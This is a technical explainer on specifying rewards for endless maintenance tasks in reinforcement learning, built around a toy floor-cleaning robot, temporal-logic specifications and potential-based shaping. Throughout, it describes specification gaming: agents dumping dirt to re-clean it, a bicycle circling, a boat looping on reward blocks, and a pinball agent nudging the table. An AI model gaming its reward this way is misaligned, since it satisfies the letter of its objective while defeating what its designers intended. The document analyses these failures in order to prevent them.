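# Specifying rewards for ongoing maintenance tasks in agents that never terminate

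## Tasks without an end, and how reinforcement learning describes them

The goal of a maintenance task is to keep a condition true over time, such as keeping a floor clean, a warehouse stocked, a house warm or a website responsive. The work never ends, because a clean floor gets dirty again. Engineers now hand some of these jobs to software that learns by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher scores. The score is the designer's main way of telling the program what to do. Most experience with writing such scores comes from jobs that finish. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) describes the behaviour of modern algorithms on jobs that do not finish as underexplored.

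### Agents, rewards and returns

Researchers call the learner the agent and everything outside its control the environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action, or a probability for each action, in each state.

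If the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, the arrangement is a Markov decision process. This condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because the designer chooses what goes into the state. If a floor gets dirty faster on the day after a party, the state has to include whether there was a party yesterday.

The agent's aim is to maximise the return, a sum of all the rewards still to come, and not just the next reward. In the usual form each reward counts for a little less the later it arrives:

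G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for using it. First, it keeps the sum finite when the rewards never stop. A reward of 1 on every step adds up to infinity without discounting, but to 1/(1 − γ) with it, which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Second, it encourages the agent to collect rewards sooner. With the same γ, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

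Murphy also interprets the discount factor γ as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. An agent that acts every tenth of a second with γ at 0.95 then has an expected lifetime of about two seconds. This assumption is reasonable for a game that may stop at any moment but odd for a boiler that has to run all winter. The main alternative is the average reward, which is the long-run reward per step. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) prefer it for long-lived agents because it emphasises long-term performance.

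A terminal state is a state in which a run ends. Mathematically, it leads only back to itself and always yields zero reward, a convention that lets one formula cover both finite and endless runs. The convention is harmless for a chess program, since nothing that happens on the board after checkmate matters.

### Episodic and continuing tasks

An episodic task is a reinforcement-learning problem divided into separate runs, or episodes. Each episode ends in a terminal state, after which the environment returns to a starting state, and later rewards don't count towards that episode. In a continuing task, the interaction never ends and all later rewards count. According to Wan and colleagues, the episodic form suits problems such as video games, where a reset is possible, the designer can fix in advance when it happens, and rewards after it do not matter. They give inventory management, content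 recommendation and portfolio management as examples of problems where the environment cannot be reset.

A continuing task may still contain resets. Wan and colleagues imagine a house-cleaning robot that gets trapped by cables and asks someone to put it back on its charging dock. The rescue would end the episode in an episodic task, but in a continuing task it is one more step, perhaps with a large penalty, and dust that settles afterwards still counts against the robot.

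The distinction therefore depends on how the designer describes the task, not on the machine. Balancing a pole on a moving cart, a classic exercise in the field, can be described either way. The designer can give a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls and then end the run, or let the run continue forever and give a reward of -1 for each fall. The choice still affects what an agent learns. Wan and colleagues trained the same algorithms on episodic and continuing versions of a set of simulated tasks, then compared the resulting policies on the continuing versions. The agents trained on the continuing versions did better by resetting more often in exchange for higher rewards between resets.

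Inventory control is an example of a continuing task at full scale. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement-learning system that, as of October 2025, decides the restocking of every product that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, its online shop for consumers, across more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. The standard loss in this field is a daily charge for each unit of demand that the shop could not meet, plus a charge for each unit left on the shelf. In the paper's simulated experiments, these charges were 0.9 and 0.1, so a day that ended ten units short added a loss of 9, and a day that ended ten units over added a loss of 1. For the real system, Alibaba uses related measures because a shop cannot directly observe the sales it missed.

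This job has no final day, but Alibaba trains on 90-day histories and runs each policy until the next retraining, which it aims to do every month and a half. The 90-day cutoff exists only in the data, and the business keeps serving customers after it. Deliveries typically take five or seven days, so an order placed on day 88 may arrive on day 95, after the record has ended.

Heating and cooling a building is also an ongoing task. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), the controller is penalized on every step for the power it draws and for each degree by which any of eight zones lies outside a band from 20 to 26 °C. For example, a zone at 18 °C adds two degrees to the penalty. The formula has no term for finishing because the task has no end.

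Trials of such controllers are usually short. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which a reinforcement-learning agent ran the heat pump of an occupied house in Indiana for a month. After a correction for weather, the heat pump used 20.9% less energy than it would have at a constant thermostat setting (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%). The house was cooler than under the model predictive controller, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. Even a month is long for this research, since all the earlier peer-reviewed field experiments in homes that the team knew of totalled 43 days. A heating system has to work for years, so the direct evidence covers only a small part of that time.

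Maintaining an online service often means keeping latency, the delay before a user gets a reply, within limits. *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes an agent that guides how a computing platform adds and removes capacity as traffic changes. The largest component of its reward, with a weight of 0.55, depends on latency. The target is 20 milliseconds, and anything above 50 counts as a violation. Here too, the agent's reward at each step depends on the system's current state. Such rewards are called state-based, whereas the agent receives a transition-based reward once, when the world changes from one state to another.

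### Reaching a goal and keeping a condition

Research on belief-desire-intention agents, programs that hold explicit goals and a library of plans for pursuing them, has more precise terms for an agent's aims. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*, distinguish achievement goals, which the agent drops once it has reached the desired state, from maintenance goals, under which the agent keeps a state true indefinitely and restores it after any violation. In their example, a Mars rover has the achievement goal of performing a particular science experiment and, at the same time, the maintenance goal of always having enough charge to get back to base.

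Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* that when an agent has no achievement goals to pursue and none of its maintenance conditions is violated, the best thing it can do is wait. Much of good maintenance consists of doing nothing, so a reward for activity will work against it.

In reinforcement learning, the designer can express the type of goal only through the reward and the rules for ending a run, and the two interact. Murphy gives a common way to write a goal as a reward, which is 1 if the agent is in the goal state and 0 otherwise. If the goal state is terminal, the agent receives the 1 once, and the formula describes an achievement goal. If the run continues, the agent receives 1 on every step it stays in the goal state, so the same formula describes a maintenance goal. A designer who copies both the reward and the terminal state from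 a goal-reaching problem into a maintenance task has specified an achievement goal by mistake.

### The cleaning robot

A very small example is enough to make most of these difficulties exact. A robot looks after one floor, which is either clean or dirty. On each step the robot can wait, clean, or dump dirt on the floor. If the robot leaves a clean floor alone, the floor becomes dirty by the next step with probability 0.1. Cleaning a dirty floor always works. Cleaning a floor that is already clean achieves nothing, and fresh dirt is as likely to arrive as if the robot had waited. A dirty floor stays dirty until the robot cleans it. The probability that the floor is clean on the next step is therefore:

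| Floor now | Wait | Clean | Dump dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Dirty | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The third action is useless to anyone who wants a clean floor. The example includes it because, under some plausible reward functions, the agent gets more reward by taking it.

The honest policy is to wait when the floor is clean and to clean when it is dirty. To find how well it does, let p be the long-run share of steps on which the floor is clean. A clean floor comes about in two ways. Either the floor was clean on the step before and no dirt arrived, which accounts for a share of 0.9p, or it was dirty and the robot cleaned it, which accounts for the whole of the remaining share, 1 − p. So

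p = 0.9p + (1 − p), which gives 1.1p = 1 and p = 10/11, or about 91%.

Counting steps gives the same figure. With a 0.1 chance of dirt on each step, the floor stays clean for ten steps on average, then is dirty for one step while the robot cleans it. The average cycle is therefore eleven steps, ten of them clean. The starting condition hardly matters. If the floor starts dirty, the probability that it is clean is 1 after one step, 0.9 after two and 0.91 after three, and it barely changes after that.

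No policy does better. A clean floor has at most a 0.9 chance of staying clean, whatever the robot does, and on a dirty floor the robot already takes the one action that helps. The floor is dirty on the remaining 9% of steps because dirt stays for one step before the robot removes it, so no agent could meet a designer's demand for a floor that is clean on every step.

### Why a goal reward fails here

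Now suppose the designer treats cleaning as a goal to reach. The floor starts dirty, and when it becomes clean, the robot receives a reward of 1 and the run ends. The honest policy earns a return of exactly 1. So does a robot that cleans the floor and then switches itself off for good, even though its floor would stay clean for only ten steps on average and then remain dirty forever. A robot that dumps dirt whenever the floor is clean, and cleans whenever it is dirty, also earns 1, although in continuous operation its floor would be clean only half the time. All three earn the same return because they differ only in what happens after the floor first becomes clean, which the return doesn't count.

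Training makes the problem worse because each run stops as soon as the floor is clean, so the robot never has to choose an action on a clean floor. It therefore gets no experience of the state in which a good robot would spend ten steps out of eleven. Its policy for that state is left over from initialisation or, in a neural network, is a by-product of what the network learned about other states. Once deployed, the robot may dump dirt even if the learning algorithm has no fault.

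Deleting the terminal state does not help if the reward still arrives only once, because all later behaviour earns the same zero reward. A more natural fix is to give the robot the goal again every time the floor gets dirty. This can work for this floor, and belief-desire-intention systems do something similar when they start a recovery plan after a violation. But a person or program must then watch the floor and send the robot out, so the agent no longer does the whole maintenance task, and its reward no longer covers all of it.

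An arrangement that responds only to violations also cannot prevent them. Wu and colleagues simulated a rover with a battery of 40 units on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. One version activated its maintenance goal only when the charge fell to 20 units. The other predicted whether it would have enough charge to get home and could recharge early. Both versions visited all the places on their list, but the predictive one used less battery. Some of that difference comes from the cautious threshold of 20, but a rover that cannot foresee a shortage needs a cautious threshold. The cleaning robot cannot prevent dirt, so this limitation would not affect it. Most real maintenance jobs, such as ordering stock or heating a house before a cold night, consist largely of acting early.

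A designer who gives up the goal reward has to make several other choices, and their order matters because each limits the next. The designer first decides what condition to require and how strictly. The next choices are whether to reward the condition itself or changes to it, how to balance it against other quantities such as energy, and how to add up rewards over a run with no last step. After that, the designer can set penalties for side effects and decide what value to assign to breakdown, replacement and shutdown. The last choices are how to train the agent and how to check that the reward produces the intended behaviour.

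## Stating exactly what must be kept up

"Keep the floor clean" could mean that the floor is never dirty, that at some point it stops getting dirty, that it keeps coming back to clean, or that it is clean most of the time. A policy can fully satisfy one of these demands and completely fail another. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for writing such demands unambiguously. An LTL formula is either true or false of an entire infinite run, and a policy's score is the probability that its run satisfies the formula.

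Two operators do most of the work. G means "at every step from now on", and F means "at some step, now or later". Combining them gives three of the four common patterns:

| Demand | Form | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Always | G p | A vaccine fridge never gets too warm |
| Eventually for good | F G p | A new heating system settles down, and the house then stays warm |
| Again and again | G F p | A patrol robot keeps returning to the gate |
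| At least a given share of the time | SS[0.9, 1] p | A website responds quickly on at least 90% of steps |

LTL cannot express the last pattern because it cannot measure long-run shares. *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (2021) adds a steady-state operator, SS, which sets lower and upper bounds on the long-run share of steps. *MULTIGAIN 2.0* (2023) describes a program that computes policies under LTL and steady-state constraints together. In the paper's example, the agent must spend at least 60% of its time in states marked green.

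### The four demands on the robot's floor

"Always clean" is impossible here because dirt eventually arrives by itself. Every policy therefore scores zero and is optimal, even one that dumps dirt at every opportunity, so the agent gets no guidance. "Eventually clean for good" fails in the same way because it requires the floor to stay clean forever from some step onwards.

The honest policy satisfies "clean again and again" with probability 1, but so does a robot that cleans once every million steps, even though its floor is clean for only about ten of those steps.

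The requirement "clean on at least 90% of steps" separates these policies. The honest robot meets it with 91%, while the robot that dumps dirt whenever the floor is clean reaches only 50%. A robot that skips cleaning one time in ten when it finds dirt still meets it, at exactly 90%. A requirement of 95% would be impossible to meet. A long-run share also doesn't measure how the dirty steps are spread out, so a floor that is repeatedly clean for nine years and then dirty for one would meet the 90% requirement.

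The designer can limit the length of each lapse with the formula G(dirty → X clean), where X means "at the next step". The honest policy satisfies this formula because cleaning always works. But the dumping robot also satisfies it, because it promptly removes the dirt it dumps. The designer needs both this response rule and the 90% share to exclude long neglect and habitual dumping.

### Turning a formula into a reward

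A learning agent needs a numerical reward at every step, whereas a formula is only true or false of an endless run as a whole. An automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states, connects the two by changing state at each step according to what is true in the world. In the common type called a Büchi automaton, some transitions are marked as accepting, and a run satisfies the formula if the automaton can make accepting transitions infinitely often.

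The designer adds the automaton's state to the state of the world, so that the agent can track progress toward meeting the demand, and gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition. An automaton that issues rewards this way is called a reward machine. For "clean again and again", the automaton needs only one state, with an accepting transition whenever the floor is clean, so the agent receives a reward of 1 for every clean step. Under average reward, the honest policy is optimal and earns 10/11 per step, even though much less cleaning would satisfy the formula.

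### When the best policy survives

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) requires a translation from formula to reward to ensure that any policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. This must hold for all transition probabilities, since the designer doesn't know them in advance.

Discounted reward can favor an option that is less likely to meet the demand. Suppose an agent must choose between two pumps, and the demand is "always running". Pump A is broken from the start with probability 0.1 and otherwise runs forever. Pump B starts out working but fails permanently with probability 1/10,000 on each step. Pump A meets the demand with probability 0.9, and pump B with probability 0, because it is certain to fail eventually. But with a reward of 1 per running step and a discount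 factor γ of 0.99, the expected discounted reward is 90 for pump A and about 99 for pump B. Raising γ to 0.99999 corrects the order, giving 90,000 for pump A and about 9,100 for pump B. If pump B's chance of failure is only one in ten million per step, however, its expected discounted reward rises to about 99,000, and the agent prefers it again.

For any fixed discount factor γ, a low enough failure rate can lead the agent to choose the wrong policy. Alur and colleagues proved that this problem is unavoidable when the task is to reach a state eventually, even if the reward can depend on the whole history. They noted that the proof adapts easily to tasks where a condition must always hold. Some methods work if γ is large enough, but how large it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

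The discounted choice may still be reasonable. Many owners would prefer a pump that lasts ten million steps on average to a one-in-ten risk of having no pump. "Always" treats a failure after ten million steps the same as a failure on the first step, so a designer who wants to treat them differently needs a different specification.

Average reward handles "always" correctly. The machine gives 1 per step until the first violation and 0 forever after, so the expected average equals the probability that no violation ever happens. But average reward can rank policies wrongly when a condition must hold "again and again". Suppose one policy has a 0.9 probability of keeping the condition true on every step and otherwise never achieves it, while another is certain to achieve it, but only on every hundredth step. The second satisfies the formula more reliably, but a reward of 1 per good step gives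 it an average of 0.01, compared with 0.9 for the first. Alur and colleagues proved that no machine whose only input is whether the condition holds can avoid this problem in every environment. They left open whether a machine built for a particular set of states and actions could.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le et al., 2024) showed that average reward can express every ω-regular demand, a class that includes everything LTL can express. The reward must have memory. If a car must visit a petrol station exactly once, a car that goes once and a car that never goes spend the rest of time in the same place, so a reward without memory gives both the same average. The paper's reward machine records which transitions the agent has seen. From these it selects a loop of behaviour, with one action for each state, that would satisfy the formula if the agent repeated it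 forever. The agent then receives 1 on every step of the loop, however rarely the condition itself occurs. The machine's size grows exponentially, and the learning guarantee holds only in the limit.

### A correct translation that rewards dumping dirt

These theorems' guarantees cover only the formula. Another automaton for "clean again and again" has two internal states. It stays in the first until the floor is clean, then takes an accepting transition, worth 1, to the second. After one step there, it returns to the first whether or not the floor is clean. It accepts the same runs as the one-state version, because a floor that is clean infinitely often will trigger infinitely many accepting transitions.

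The best policy is now to dump dirt during the ignored step and then clean it up. The robot can earn at most one reward every two steps. To earn it every time, it needs the floor to be clean on each step that counts, and only dumping dirt this way guarantees that. This policy earns 0.5 per step. A robot that never dumps dirt has a 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 probability of finding fresh dirt on a step that counts and having to wait one more step, so it earns 1/2.09, or about 0.48 per step.

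The loop construction has the same weakness. The loop "dump when clean, clean when dirty" satisfies the formula, and if the machine selects it, the honest policy departs from the loop and loses the reward. Both translations are correct, but the formula doesn't distinguish a well-kept floor from one that is dirty half the time. A designer who cares about the difference has to specify it, for instance as the share of steps on which the floor must be clean.

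### Learning the demand in a single run

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, study an agent that must learn during one uninterrupted run. They consider only absolute liveness demands, which remain satisfied if any finite stretch of behaviour is added at the beginning, so no early mistake can ruin the run. This class includes "again and again" and "eventually for good", but not "always", which a single dirty step violates permanently.

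They also assume that the agent can get from any state of the world to any other. This is true of the robot's floor, because the robot can both make and remove dirt. Under these two assumptions, the best achievable probability of satisfying a demand is either 0 or 1. On the floor, that probability is 0 for "eventually clean for good" and 1 for "clean again and again".

Adding an automaton can remove the agent's freedom of movement. For the demand "eventually always a, or eventually never a", the automaton commits to one of the alternatives and cannot go back, so an agent that explores the wrong one is stuck. An extra action fixes this by returning the automaton to its initial state without changing the world. The agent gets 1 for an accepting transition, a negative reward c for this reset, and 0 otherwise.

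The penalty for each reset has to be large enough that resetting forever is always worse than eventually stopping. Suppose that, among fixed policies that keep resetting, the lowest frequency is one reset every 50 steps. A penalty above 50 then gives all of these policies a negative average reward, whereas a policy that eventually stops resetting averages at least 0. The designer doesn't know the lowest frequency beforehand. In the experiments, the team tuned the penalty by hand, to values between 1 and 150.

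The team compared the method with two earlier ones based on discounting, in ten small simulated worlds of 4 to 2,592 states. Without resetting the environment, they tried 200 random combinations of settings for each method in each world, training each combination for 10 million steps. In many worlds, no combination worked for the earlier methods. In every world, at least one combination let the new method satisfy the demand with probability 1, though this doesn't show that good settings are easy to find. When the earlier methods were allowed resets, training times were comparable. In a 16-state world the new method took 1 second and the earlier ones took 20 and 10, but in a 1,296-state world the new method took 16 seconds and the earlier ones took about 3 each.

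The paper also considers an agent that must satisfy a demand first and maximise some other reward second. In its example, the condition holds in one place, and the agent earns 1 per step for staying in another. An agent that spends k steps earning and then visits the first place averages k/(k + 2), which is 0.998 for k = 998. By making each absence longer than the last, it can bring the average up to 1 and still satisfy "again and again". Strict priority therefore barely protects upkeep when the demand is this weak. Requiring the condition to hold 90% of the time would limit the competing activity to a tenth of the agent's time.

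### What no amount of data can settle

A machine that never fails satisfies "always running" with probability 1, while one that fails once in a billion steps satisfies it with probability 0, and a trial of reasonable length is not enough to tell them apart. Alur and colleagues used this sensitivity to rare failures to prove that no algorithm that starts with no knowledge of the transition probabilities can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for "always" within a number of mistakes fixed in advance.

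*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) works around the obstacle for demands to reach a state, and the other LTL demands can be reduced to these. Its algorithm uses no reward. It guesses the smallest transition probability in the world, starting at 1/2, then halves the guess and tightens its error tolerance at each stage. With probability 1, it produces only optimal policies after some finite stage. But that stage depends on the unknown probabilities, so an operator cannot tell when the algorithm has reached it. The method also needs a resettable simulator.

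Another option is to change the logic. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) uses a version of LTL in which small errors in the probabilities have only small effects, so an algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy from a bounded amount of data. However, violations further in the future matter less, as they do with discounted reward.

### Temporary and permanent violations

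If the reward depends only on whether a formula holds, it is the same for a dirty floor and a ruined one when both violate the formula. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, propose four rewards, one for each status the formula can have after the steps taken so far. The formula is temporarily true if it holds now but could still fail, and temporarily false if it fails now but could still hold. It is permanently true or permanently false if no continuation can change whether it holds. The designer sets the four values, and at each step the agent receives the one for the current status. This needs no more automaton states than rewarding only satisfaction of the formula.

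This proposal evaluates its logic on finite histories, which changes what the patterns mean. "Always clean" is temporarily true until the first dirt arrives and permanently false from then on. If the designer assigns a reward of 1 to "temporarily true" and 0 to "permanently false", the robot gets no reward after about ten steps and has no reason to clean again. "Always eventually clean", evaluated on a history that ends now, is true exactly when the floor is clean now. Its status is therefore always either temporarily true or temporarily false, and assigning these rewards of 1 and 0 gives the robot 1 for each step on which the floor is clean.

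Permanent statuses suit damage the agent cannot undo. A designer could add the formula "the floor is never ruined", with a reward of −5 once it is permanently false. On an endless run that penalty never stops, so under average reward, ruining the floor on step ten is no worse than ruining it on step ten million.

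## Rewarding a condition or rewarding a change

A designer who has decided how clean the floor must be still has to choose what earns the reward. Rewarding the amount of dirt removed gives the robot a reason to put dirt on the floor, even though that amount is easy to weigh and looks like the robot's output. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's (1995) textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a vacuum cleaner scored on the dirt it cleans up. A clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. In a later edition of the chapter, the agent dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and cleans it up again. That edition proposes awarding one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise.

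The cleaning robot can exploit its reward in the same way. Suppose it earns 1 each time it cleans a dirty floor. A robot that never adds dirt cleans once every eleven steps on average, so it earns 1/11 per step. A robot that dumps dirt whenever the floor is clean can clean on every second step, so it earns 1/2 per step.

| Policy | 1 per cleaning | 1 per clean step |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/11 (0.09) | 10/11 (0.91) |
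| Dump when clean, clean when dirty | 1/2 (0.50) | 1/2 (0.50) |
| Never clean | 0 | 0 |

The dumping robot receives more than five times as much transition-based reward as the honest one. The honest robot receives more state-based reward, because the other robot loses a clean step by dumping. For the same reason, state-based rewards help against offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own work to satisfy a side-effect penalty.

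### Loops that pay

A loop is a sequence of states that ends where it began. Since each lap returns the world to its starting state, rewards for changing the world should sum to zero over the lap. If the sum is positive for some loop, and the agent can repeat that loop by its own actions, it can collect the reward without limit. The robot's loop runs from clean to dirty and back to clean, for a total reward of 0 + 1 = 1. A robot that never dumps dirt also goes round this loop, but dumping shortens the average lap from eleven steps to two.

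This test applies only to transition-based rewards. Under a state-based reward, staying clean is a loop with a positive total, and it is the behaviour the designer wants.

Several well-known failures come from shaping, or giving a learner extra rewards on the way to a result so that it doesn't have to stumble on the whole solution first. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list of programs that met the letter of their objective but missed the intention, the agent was rewarded for progress towards the goal but not penalized for moving away, and it learned to ride in a stable circle. A lap that took the bicycle 20 metres closer to the goal and then 20 metres further away would earn the reward for 20 metres of progress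 every time.

The same list describes a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball. It learned to reach the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as fast as possible. The entry, which credits Ng and colleagues, is one sentence long and gives no measurements, but the behavior makes sense because the robot was rewarded each time it regained contact and was not penalized for losing it.

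Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, also wanted to reward small steps such as kicking the ball. They bred a simulated soccer team by genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and alters the programs that score well. Getting near the ball earned thousandths of a point, kicking it earned hundredths, and a goal earned one point, while a win earned 20 points more than a draw. Once a team could score goals, extra kicks made almost no difference to its total.

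That arrangement relies on a limit to the reward an agent can earn by kicking in one game. In an endless run, an agent can collect a small bonus any number of times, so the designer has to compare the bonus with the reward the agent gives up to get it. Suppose the robot earns 1 per clean step plus a bonus b for each cleaning. The honest policy then averages (10 + b)/11 per step, and the dumping policy averages (1 + b)/2. Dumping earns more once b exceeds 1, because a dirty step that ends in cleaning then earns more than a clean step. If b is below 1, the bonus is harmless on this floor. But a robot that could dump and clean within a single step, without the floor ever counting as dirty, would gain by doing so at every step, however small the bonus.

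Many more loops occur in video games. DeepMind (2020) describes an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners that got a reward for hitting green blocks along the track, so its best policy was to go in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. In another entry on the list, a pinball agent nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over a high-scoring switch.

### Charging for decline

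Penalizing the robot when the floor gets dirty does not fix the problem. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 when the floor becomes clean and a penalty of d when it becomes dirty, whatever the cause. Each lap then has a net reward of 1 − d. If d is less than 1, the robot still gains reward from each lap, and dumping is still the fastest way to complete one. If d is more than 1, each lap loses reward, so the robot does best to let the floor get dirty once and leave it that way.

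That leaves d = 1, which pays for improvement and charges equally for decline. Let x be 1 when the floor is clean and 0 when it is dirty. The reward for a step is the new x minus the old one, and over T steps everything in the middle cancels:

(x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (x_T − x_{T−1}) = x_T − x₀

The total reward always lies between −1 and 1, however long the run lasts, so the average reward goes to zero for every policy. The honest robot, the dumping robot and a robot that never cleans all tie, so no value of d makes the honest policy the single best one under average reward.

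Rewarding changes in any quantity that stays within limits gives a long-run average reward of zero. A heating controller that earns 1 for each degree of warming and loses 1 for each degree of cooling averages zero whether it keeps the house at 12 °C or at 21 °C. A running tally of dirt removed grows without limit, so rewarding its growth doesn't average to zero, but this is the same as the original reward per cleaning.

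Discounting changes the result, because a fine that comes later weighs less. Let V be the return under the state-based reward:

V = x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + …

The return under the reward for changes is

(x₁ − x₀) + γ(x₂ − x₁) + γ²(x₃ − x₂) + …

The terms with a plus sign add up to (V − x₀)/γ, and the terms with a minus sign add up to −V. The return is therefore

−x₀/γ + ((1 − γ)/γ) × V

The first part depends only on the floor's initial state, so the agent ranks policies exactly as it would under the state-based reward, with the honest policy first. But the differences between the policies' values are multiplied by (1 − γ)/γ, which is 1/99 when γ is 0.99.

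The shrinkage doesn't alter the best policy as long as cleaning is free. Suppose instead that each cleaning costs the robot c, for electricity. Under the state-based reward, one cleaning makes the floor clean from the next step, and it stays clean through each further step with probability 0.9. That is worth

γ + 0.9γ² + 0.81γ³ + … = γ/(1 − 0.9γ)

or about 9.1 when γ is 0.99, so the robot cleans if c is below 9.1. Under the reward for changes, the robot earns 1 at once and pays 1 when the dirt comes back. The expected discounted fine is 0.1γ/(1 − 0.9γ), or about 0.91, so cleaning is worth doing only if it costs less than about 0.09.

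| Discount factor γ | Highest worthwhile cost, 1 per clean step | Highest worthwhile cost, +1 for becoming clean and −1 for becoming dirty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 9.1 | 0.092 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 0.0099 |

A more far-sighted agent should spend more on upkeep. It does so under the state-based reward, but it spends less under the reward for changes because it gives nearly full weight to the future fine.

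At γ = 0.99 the designer could restore the balance by multiplying the reward for changes by 99. But the right multiplier depends on γ, which engineers often adjust to make training work. If someone later raised γ to 0.999 without changing the multiplier, the highest worthwhile cost would fall from 9.1 to about 1.

### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping looks almost the same as paying for improvement and charging for decline, but it has no effect at all on the best policy. The designer gives each state a score Φ, called its potential, and adds this to the ordinary reward on every step:

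F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

The only new element is the γ. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out why it matters. Write s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states the agent passes through. The discounted sum of F over T steps is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each score in between appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Both terms carry the same power of γ, so they cancel. If the scores are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero over an endless run, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore adds the same constant to the return of every policy that starts from that state. The best policy stays the same, and so does the ordering of all the others by return, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*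 (2025) points out.

Suppose Φ is 1 when the robot's floor is clean and 0 when it is dirty, and γ is 0.99. The shaping reward is then 0.99 when the floor becomes clean, −1 when it becomes dirty, −0.01 when it stays clean and 0 when it stays dirty. A robot that dumps dirt and then cleans it up collects −1 + 0.99 × 0.99 = −0.0199 over the two steps. A robot that waits while the floor stays clean collects the same amount, −0.01 − 0.99 × 0.01 = −0.0199. As Bahrpeyma stresses, single steps in a loop can still carry a positive reward. But with this form of shaping, no policy can raise its return by repeating a loop, so the bicycle would have gained nothing by circling.

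The comparison also explains the small incentive that remained under the previous reward. Giving +1 for improvement and −1 for decline is the same as potential-based shaping plus 0.01 for every step that ends with a clean floor, and that 0.01 is the robot's only incentive to keep the floor clean.

Potential-based shaping therefore cannot be the whole reward for a maintenance task. By itself it gives every policy the same return, so the slightest penalty for cleaning would make neglect the best choice. It should be added to a state-based reward. The robot then gets an immediate 0.99 when it cleans, which can help it learn sooner that cleaning is useful, and the largest cleaning penalty it will accept is still 9.1.

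Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives another reason why potential-based shaping is harmless. Many algorithms keep a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the return that follows from taking that action. Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose starting Q-values have the potential added. Under many common rules for choosing actions, the two also behave identically. The shaping therefore acts as an initial guess that experience can correct. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming this equivalence for neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

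A poor initial guess can still slow learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* shows that the benefit of shaping depends on the starting Q-values and the ordinary rewards, and that adding a constant to all the potentials can improve it. If the robot's designer set the potentials to 0 for clean and −1 for dirty, the shaping reward for staying clean would be 0 instead of −0.01, but the robot would get 0.01 for staying dirty. The best policy is the same either way, but early in training the learner may respond to the sign of these small rewards.

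Ng, Harada and Russell published the theorem behind this in 1999. According to Bahrpeyma, its converse also holds, so apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it, no other reward for transitions is certain to preserve the best policy in every environment. A different form may still be safe in a particular environment, as a cleaning bonus below 1 is on this floor, but the designer has to know the environment to be sure.

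Under average reward, the plain difference Φ(next state) − Φ(present state) can shape rewards without changing the best policy, since it averages to zero. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) extends the idea to potentials that score actions as well as states, and derives them from an LTL formula. The formula serves as advice, so the agent can recover the best policy even if that policy violates the formula. To do this, it adds the potentials back to its learned values when choosing actions after training.

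The designer will probably want to revise the potentials at some point during an endless run. Bahrpeyma reports that the guarantee still holds if each step uses the old score for the state the agent leaves and the score in force on arrival for the state it enters. Errors can arise when the algorithm learns from stored records of earlier steps. Suppose the designer raises the score of a clean floor from 1 to 2, and the software updates only the arrival half of an old record in which the floor stayed clean. The shaping reward in that record changes from −0.01 to 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98. Recomputing both halves with the new score avoids this error, although each revision still changes the learner's target.

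### When an event deserves the reward

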